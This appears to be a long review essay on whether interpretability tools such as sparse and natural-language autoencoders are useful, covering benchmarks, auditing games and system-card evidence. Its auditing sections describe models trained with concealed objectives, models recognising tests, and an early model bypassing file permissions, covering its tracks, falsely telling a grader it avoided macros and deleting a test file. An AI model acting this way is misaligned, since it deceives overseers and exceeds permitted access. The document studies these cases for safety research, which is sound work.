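*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used 113 datasets because a single task might happen to suit ordinary probes. Each dataset had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The paper studied Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

With this many datasets, some autoencoder probes will win by luck. To account for this, the researchers imagined an engineer who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and they scored that method on separate test data. They compared an engineer with five ordinary methods to one who also had autoencoder probes. When there was plenty of balanced data, the second engineer chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall, which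 can happen when a probe leads on the validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, and tried four:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- unbalanced data, with as few as 5% of the examples in one class
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped
- changed inputs, such as sentences translated into another language

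Autoencoder probes gave no average advantage in any of them, and on changed inputs they often did worse than an ordinary probe. For example, a feature described too broadly as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

These results conflicted with an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers, who saw a slight advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset. The Anthropic researchers had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement, a way to learn which tokens to attend to, and the rate fell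 to 8.7%. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, early gains for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared during the project once the team found a strong baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing under ordinary conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant, so those 14 months of design changes had at best a small effect on this task.

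The researchers ran all the main experiments on layer 20 because the ordinary probes worked best there, but an autoencoder might isolate some of the concepts better at another layer.

### AxBench

Probing only tests whether a method can detect a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, on two sizes of Gemma 2. For each of two layers in each model, the researchers took 500 concepts from a public list of automatically generated labels for autoencoder features. A language model then wrote passages containing each concept, plus some deliberately confusing passages that used a related word in a different sense.

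For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. A 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, as does nonsense about the concept.

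| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model to judge the text, or add an instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Train a small change to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Train all the weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Train a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
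| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder | Use the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder with selection | Use the feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Find the main direction among differences between pairs of examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Find the direction in which examples of the concept vary most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
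| Linear probe | Train a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Learn a direction that makes example answers more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Count the words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Estimate what influences a trained classifier | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradients | A simpler version of the same idea | 0.246 | – |

Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts. The other figures are averages over both models.

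Prompting was by far the best way to steer. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders stayed at about 0.16. The difference in means, which requires only subtraction, scored much closer to the autoencoders than to prompting, with a win rate of 58.7% against the autoencoders.

A method that detects concepts well does not necessarily steer a model well. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting known concepts, where it beat the autoencoders, but among the worst for steering, where the autoencoders did better.

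Much of the autoencoders' trouble with detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose features using the same examples as the other methods, their detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor performance.

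### SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Two other benchmarks from 2025 were designed specifically for interpretability methods. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, mainly compares autoencoders with one another. Its eight measures include reconstruction, detecting a concept with a few features, and removing one concept without disturbing others. It also checks whether general features fail to activate when they should, as the "starts with L" feature did for "lion".

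Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on more than 200 autoencoders of eight designs and found that better scores on traditional measures such as reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct activations from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole, did slightly worse on the traditional measures but were best at keeping concepts separate, especially with large dictionaries. Poor separation is a known fault of autoencoders, so this is a real improvement, but beating other autoencoders doesn't show that a design can beat a probe.

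The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, covers four tasks and five models. One part tests circuit-finding methods by measuring how well the components they select preserve a behaviour. The best methods either estimated how much each component or connection affects the output, or learned which ones to keep.

The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores the result of one step of a known algorithm, such as the 1 to carry when adding 7 and 5. Researchers check the proposed location with interchange interventions, as in the XOR experiments. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant direction from examples of the step, did best. Autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

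This last result is in some ways worse for autoencoders than losing to prompting, because the task is about the model's own mechanism. It also somewhat supports Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too early. But it doesn't count against mechanistic interpretability in general, since the winning method belongs to the same field.

### Results from 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) made the most direct challenge to AxBench. They thought bad labels had made autoencoders look worse than they are. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. They filtered out rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then tested the 50 best matches from each forum on the larger Gemma model.

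These features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored about 0.6 on that model. Prompting was still better. When Jørgensen and Hansen used randomly chosen features with their public labels, they got low scores again, so the original measurement seems to have been sound, though they dispute its interpretation.

Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison is more favourable to autoencoders than AxBench's. In AxBench, each method has to steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that most clearly matched a concept. They also took LoRA's score from the earlier paper instead of running it on the new topics, which may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The experiment shows that some features have strong effects that match their labels, but not that an engineer who wants a particular concept will find a feature for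 it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

Other results were less encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part of the network kept its random starting values. When probes could use five features, the partly random autoencoders did only 3–8% worse. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's concepts.

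*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduces a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels. On the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, the same design was only marginally better than the other autoencoders. Most of the gain on the first benchmark therefore did not carry over to the second, which measures nearly the same thing.

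By late 2026, the case against using autoencoders for steering was weaker than in early 2025, although prompting still worked better. The new results gave engineers no reason to prefer autoencoders to an ordinary probe for detecting a known concept when they had labelled examples.

### Detection and discovery

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons test the wrong thing, because they measure how well each method detects a known concept. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must already have thought of harmful intent and collected examples of it. An autoencoder can be trained without doing either, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

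Smith and colleagues largely accept that autoencoders are most promising for discovery. Their experience with question marks is an example, since nobody had set up the autoencoder to detect punctuation. But testing the reply fairly requires comparing autoencoders with other discovery methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues came close to doing this. An autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences were mislabelled. When three language models were used to vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the results differed from the official labels in 25% of cases. In another dataset, a feature that seemed to distinguish AI-written from human text responded mostly to punctuation. The AI text was more likely to end with a full stop and the human text with a space.

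The researchers then found that ordinary probes could have revealed both problems. One probe's disagreements with the CoLA labels also exposed many of the errors. When they ran the other on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

This weakens the claim that autoencoders were necessary for these discoveries, but the researchers checked the probes after learning from the autoencoders what to look for. Someone starting with only a probe might not have thought to check. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single feature was also considerably more accurate than the probe, which was trained on the faulty labels.

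Autoencoders have outperformed other methods in a more direct comparison, though outside the study of model internals. In 2025 Movva and colleagues used them to suggest hypotheses about what distinguishes two groups of texts, such as headlines that get many clicks and headlines that get few. On artificial datasets with known answers, their method recovered more of the right hypotheses than the other methods did. On real datasets it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. This is good evidence that autoencoders can help with discovery, but the discoveries were about the texts rather than how a language model works.

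*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested discovery, using artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. This makes it hard to treat a dictionary as the result of a thorough search, especially since different training runs find different features. But real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, and an investigator may need only one surprising feature.

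Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks that discovering the unexpected accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He is more interested in cases where people know what they are looking for but can't collect examples that isolate it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They read descriptions of the classifier's features and removed the ones related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession.

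Here too, a simple method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, worked on the same task. Marks concedes the task was easier than he had expected, and he is now less confident that the approach will work on more complicated tasks. He still thinks interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost no other technique could. He adds that searching the training data was a good baseline in the hidden-goal game. In both cases, researchers found the strong baseline only after the interpretability method had succeeded.

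### Usefulness and truth

If a method loses to a baseline, an engineer has a good reason not to use it for that task. The loss is weaker evidence about whether the method describes the model correctly. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary, with every concept in the model, might not produce better probes. An ordinary probe learns directly from labelled examples, and a few correct concepts do not necessarily generalise better than many weak clues.

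In the discussion with Marks, one reader described a case in which a better description of the model would get a worse score. Suppose a model's concept of harm differs slightly from the dataset's, for example by including violent scenes in novels. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would label those scenes harmful and lose points, while a probe trained on the dataset would learn to exclude them. The feature would still predict the model's refusals better. The reader therefore suggested testing whether features can predict what the model will do next, instead of whether they match human labels.

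This argument doesn't apply to every failure. The description of the "living room" feature was inaccurate, regardless of how anyone hoped to use the feature. The probe on reconstructed activations did worse because the reconstruction had lost information from the model's activations. These results are more informative than a ranking because they show specific ways the dictionaries were wrong or incomplete.

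Marks also says that the lesson to draw when autoencoders lose depends on which method beats them. If it is another interpretability technique, such as distributed alignment search, researchers should think less of autoencoders but not of the field. If it is prompting, or a probe used only as a classifier, the task didn't require interpretability, and the result is a reason to value the whole field less.

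Beating simpler methods wouldn't prove that a description of the model was true, either. In AxBench, a method that only counted words detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, almost as good as the best autoencoder features and much better than the labelled ones. It used none of the model's activations, so its score isn't evidence of what the model represents.

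## Have they revealed anything unknown about models in use?

Benchmarks of known concepts can't show whether developers can learn anything new about a model from interpretability. Researchers have tested this more directly by hiding objectives in models and asking others to find them. Anthropic has also examined the internals of new Claude models before releasing them. A discovery matters most if it is new, correct and hard to make by simpler methods, such as reading transcripts or searching the training data.

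### Auditing games

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing its reward model. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's team invented an Oxford study listing 52 mistaken preferences of reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on documents about the study, then taught it to act on 47 of the preferences while concealing that it did so.

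Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts meant to elicit it. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and failed. Access clearly mattered, but because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, we can't tell how much interpretability contributed to their success.

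Later work suggests that the solutions depended heavily on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents could solve the same problem with an autoencoder trained on the documents about the invented study, but not with one trained on text that left them out. This fits the Google DeepMind team's suspicion that some solutions amounted to searching for the incriminating documents.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

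| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent's side supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model, using a second language model to write a wide range of prompts. Tools that use the model's internals helped only in the easier cases. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing it, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, these tools made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

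The agent was partly responsible for the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues and still not help, because the agent rarely used it, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so *AuditBench* shows only what one inexpensive model could do with them. A developer would still want to know this before automating an audit with that model.

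The choice of test model also affects how useful interpretability appears. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model with a planted bias states it and how often an auditor finds it by ordinary questioning. Interpretability looks unnecessary when the model often states its bias, even though it might help with a model that rarely does.

Testing interpretability tools on planted behaviours can also make them look more useful than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help predict how editing a prompt changes a model's ordinary behaviour. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to optimise their use. The same kinds of tools did help with models trained to have one narrow peculiarity. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral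 Counterfactuals* (2026) replies that activations can show which internal representations carry the influence of an edit, though its evidence comes from one setting and one type of intervention.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known result from a model in use comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which was released with the model in September 2025 and describes its abilities and safety tests. In 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself, it never did. But in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so Anthropic wanted to know how it would behave if it didn't think it was being tested.

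The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. Some of the features that had grown most on the safety tests were for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The researchers added six other features and four directions calculated from pairs of prompts, such as one about an AI "undergoing testing" and one about an AI talking to a user. They then subtracted each of the 14 directions in turn, at every token, and repeated the tests.

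| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions after subtraction | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Strong steering can damage a model and make it behave oddly, so the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength as the test-related features. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the content of the directions matters. The random features are a less exact control for the four directions calculated from prompts, because those directions had different lengths.

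The 8% misalignment rate is an unreliable estimate of the true rate, because it was the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave between 0% and 5%. With 100 prompts, sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 4% to 15%. The researchers had also adjusted the strength of the steering to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent.

The cause is uncertain too. A direction might represent both recognition of tests and ethical conduct, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this less likely, because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model did its routine tasks, then deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic finds it most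 plausible that the model pays more attention to its principles when it recognises a test.

The results do support the narrower conclusion that Sonnet 4.5's good scores depended partly on recognising the tests. They don't suggest that it was worse than earlier models, since even after steering it misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points to further evidence that the improvement was mostly genuine. The model also did better in situations that could easily have arisen in ordinary use, where it had no way of knowing it was being tested.

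Discovering that the model recognised tests didn't require interpretability, because its output mentioned being tested. Anthropic could have discarded the transcripts that mentioned it, but few would have remained, and the model might have recognised a test without mentioning it. Making the tests more realistic would have addressed the problem more directly but taken longer. Steering gave a quick, rough answer using the existing tests. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because they don't have the model's weights.

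### Natural-language autoencoders

By 2026 Anthropic's researchers could also get descriptions of activations in ordinary sentences. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector **h** and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the two vectors:

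error = ‖**h** − reconstruction(text)‖²

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers gradually began producing gibberish while the reconstructions got better. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage, and first trained the verbaliser on the resulting text. The descriptions therefore sound like thoughts from the start, whether or not they are accurate.

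The most convincing discovery concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder indicated that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker well before replying. The researchers guessed that the training data contained foreign prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language, and they then found such examples.

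This finding was new, and the training data confirmed it. It was probably not very hard to make, since a model answering in the wrong language is a reason to check the data for mismatched languages. But the autoencoder suggested the more specific idea that the prompts were translations, without anyone having to think of the right question.

The autoencoders also produce false claims. One wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's internal processing.

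*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this problem follows from the training objective. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does, just as a shelf mark lets a librarian find a book without describing its contents.

Bazzani and Mossing's experiments in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support the argument. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. After the first 100 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model might have solved a maths problem and less useful for dating an old book. Briefly rewarding true claims about the text at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate,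 but doing so for longer made them vague.

An autoencoder's initial training also affects its descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when an autoencoder started from implausible descriptions, a language model judged only 0.7% of its eventual claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the original version. The difference should have been much smaller if activations alone determined the descriptions.

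A related objection is that the verbaliser may recover and comment on the text the model has just read, which an auditor could read directly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which several models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it receive the same message, so differences between the descriptions can't come from the message. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers described the differences between such models and their originals and recovered the secret word in most cases, so the descriptions contain more than a paraphrase of the input. In detecting models that had become broadly misaligned, autoencoders beat a method that only questions the model but lost to the best existing ways of comparing two models.

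For the model with the invented Oxford study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the hidden objective without access to any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this, and sparse autoencoders didn't help. The verbaliser was a copy of the trained model, so it had the relevant knowledge in its weights, but an auditor of a real model could make such a copy too. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not of the objective behind them.

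Here too, a simple keyword search did very well under the right conditions. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, found those documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents that could also search the later training data were less successful because they spent their time there. Natural-language autoencoders are therefore most valuable when no document describes the fault, or when nobody knows where to look.

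Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age or native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself, so the descriptions brought out knowledge it couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Auditors who have a stronger model may only need to show it the transcript.

Outsiders can check the method more easily than the Sonnet 4.5 result, because Anthropic has released the training code and autoencoders for several open models. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at nearly the same design. The findings about Claude are harder to check. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation and turned the change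 into a steering direction, which made the model give more odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the original behaviour was so sensitive to technical settings that it didn't seem to occur in the public version of Opus 4.6.

### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's safety team has used these tools mainly to look for things a model recognises but doesn't mention. On ten of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten tests, the model never said so. The researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions from the autoencoder mentioned a test. This rule could easily produce false alarms, because if one description in 100 wrongly mentioned a test, about 40% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing would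 be flagged. But only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations just before each of its replies. In simulated safety audits, 7.6% of the replies involved some awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. Results from a probe trained to detect the same awareness matched the descriptions of the activations only weakly, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The difference between audits and ordinary use is more credible because it is large.

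The steering experiments had also improved since Sonnet 4.5, as the researchers now compared test-related directions with directions calculated from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Subtracting the test-related directions from an early version of Mythos Preview made it more willing to help with misuse, but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Even with this steering, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. As with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic attributed part of the good behaviour to test awareness but still considered the new model an improvement.

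Several of the card's most alarming cases depended less on interpretability. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way around its file permissions and wrote the code to delete itself afterwards. The model explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, while the verbaliser's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The internal evidence made the innocent explanation less believable, but the model had already called its plan "sneaky". In another case, it came across the answer to its task and reasoned out loud about how to avoid suspicion. No worrying feature was active when it ran the search that exposed the answer, which suggests the search was an honest mistake. But features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model covered up what it had seen.

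A transcript from training is a better example of something that ordinary reading would miss. The model had instructions not to use macros, used them anyway, and added a line to its script saying it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser described the line as a trick to mislead one. A suspicious programmer might have guessed this from the line itself. In a second transcript, the model deleted a test file, and about 10% of the descriptions referred to grading. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected that the autoencoders were too small. That may be right, but the disagreement should cast some doubt on the descriptions if agreement between tools counts as confirmation.

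The card's most surprising finding was that steering an early version of the model along directions for calm, positive emotions made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while steering it toward frustration and paranoia made it less likely. The researchers found that positive emotions reduced the time the model spent deliberating. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity in the positive directions, which makes the finding more credible than steering alone would. The effect would have been difficult to find by reading transcripts. Outsiders would need to test open models to know how general it is.

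A feature's meaning didn't always predict its effect. In one case, strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse to search for passwords, and weakening it also stopped the search, because the model tried ordinary solutions instead. When the researchers tried to explain how training had changed such behaviour, they couldn't trace the change to particular internal representations. They had more success searching the training data for key phrases.

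Anthropic continued this monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. Bazzani and Mossing report that while training Opus 4.8, researchers again found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither its instructions nor its output mentioned. Finding this during training is more useful than finding it afterwards because developers can still fix a task that rewards the wrong thing.

### A "global workspace" in Claude

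In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a broader claim about how language models are organised. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the models contain something functionally similar to the shared workspace described by a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to that theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part enters the workspace, where a person can talk about it, reason with it and use it for many purposes.

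Their evidence relies on the Jacobian lens, the tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey later refined. As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, the lens measures how activations affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. In simplified form:

effect of a direction on a word = average of (change in the word's score ÷ size of a small step in that direction)

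Suppose a step of 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another. The effects per unit step are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. A direction with a large average effect represents something the model is poised to output, even if it doesn't output it in a given context. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such representations the J-space, and report that it has all five properties they expected of a workspace.

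One expected property of the workspace is that the model can report its contents. The method partly builds this in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The tests of reasoning and flexible use are more informative, because a direction that makes the model say "spider" does not necessarily help it work out how many legs a spider has.

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey before the paper was final, and it changed partly in response. This was closer scrutiny than many papers receive, but it wasn't a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* goes a little further by reproducing a small example on an open model. It also warns that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective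 experiences.

The logit lens, an older and simpler tool, treats activations from the middle of a model as though they came from its last layer and reads off the most likely words. Like the new lens, it can reveal concepts that don't appear in the model's output. The new lens might be a better version of it, but the claim that models have a workspace goes further than showing that either tool can find a word. Outside researchers could test that claim by removing the J-space from an open model and checking whether deliberate reasoning suffers much more than automatic skills such as grammar. They could also check whether removing an equally large set of other directions has the same effect.

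### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Interpretability might also reveal facts about the world that a model has learned and people haven't. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a good test case because it became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract concepts from it that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. They illustrated each concept with chess positions and gave these to four leading grandmasters, who got better at solving them.

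Passing this test is harder than producing a description that sounds right. Experts would have learned little from meaningless concepts, and a chess program can check whether a proposed move is good. The grandmasters could also judge the positions themselves rather than trust the researchers.

With only four players, though, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practising on unusual positions with a very strong program's solutions. Players had already learned new ideas from AlphaZero by studying its published games, without looking inside the network. A larger study could give one group positions chosen by the interpretability method and another group positions where AlphaZero's move differs most from what strong humans play. If the first group improved more on new positions, they would have learned something from the concepts that the second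 group did not learn from AlphaZero's moves alone.

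## Why do experts who see the same record disagree?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who has often criticised mechanistic interpretability, wrote in October 2024 that the AlphaZero study might be the most impressive interpretability research so far. He also thought the field had barely begun to produce tools that beat the alternatives at a useful task. Most experts in this dispute have similarly mixed views. They cite many of the same results but start from different assumptions about how neural networks work and how much time researchers have.

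### Can a large model have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on compression. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a complete explanation of that length would be about a billion times shorter than an advanced model's weights. If such an explanation existed, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They also compare models to drivers, who often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences contributed.

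This is a good argument against a single summary of everything a model does, but a weaker one against explanations of particular decisions. The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt explains one answer and can leave out nearly everything else the model has learned. A commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that to be certain of even such a narrow explanation, one has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires understanding the rest of the model. The compression problem therefore still applies for anyone who wants certainty, but not for someone who will accept a well-supported explanation that might be wrong.

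Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the history of the field, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding components that seemed to be responsible for one task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The example does suggest that the explanation was incomplete and took a lot of work to produce. Some of their other examples are less relevant, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision without explaining how the model computes it. Their essay also came out in May 2025, before most of the audits of Claude and the recent work on neurons.

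Some critics of autoencoders prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives their approach some support, since simple directions calculated from pairs of prompts were enough to suppress the model's recognition of tests. But these critics don't hold their own approach to the standard they apply to autoencoders. In AxBench, LAT, a representation engineering technique, steered slightly worse than autoencoder features did, and even the difference in means steered much worse than prompting.

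In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to several objections of this kind. He notes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology to argue the opposite, pointing out that nobody explains an organism starting from subatomic particles. Both sides can cite biology because biologists have explained a great deal about cells without completely explaining any organism.

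Potts also lists cases in which interpretability led to better models:

- In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing an image classifier's decisions to find a design that set a record on ImageNet, a standard benchmark.
- The discovery of induction heads influenced BASED and H3, two alternatives to the standard transformer.
- Researchers who studied how transformers represent the order of words found better schemes for doing so, which helped to make today's very long inputs possible.

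These cases refute the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. However, Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, including informal studies of attention. A field defined that broadly is almost certain to be useful, so its usefulness is weak evidence that reverse engineering deserves more money.

Potts is more pessimistic about safety. In 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering. OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. Potts wrote that August that he still had no safety success story. Anthropic published its Sonnet 4.5 experiment a month later, but it improved a test rather than the model. The case of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian is closer to what he wanted, because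 an interpretability tool led researchers to the cause, which was mistranslated training data, though the fault wasn't dangerous.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

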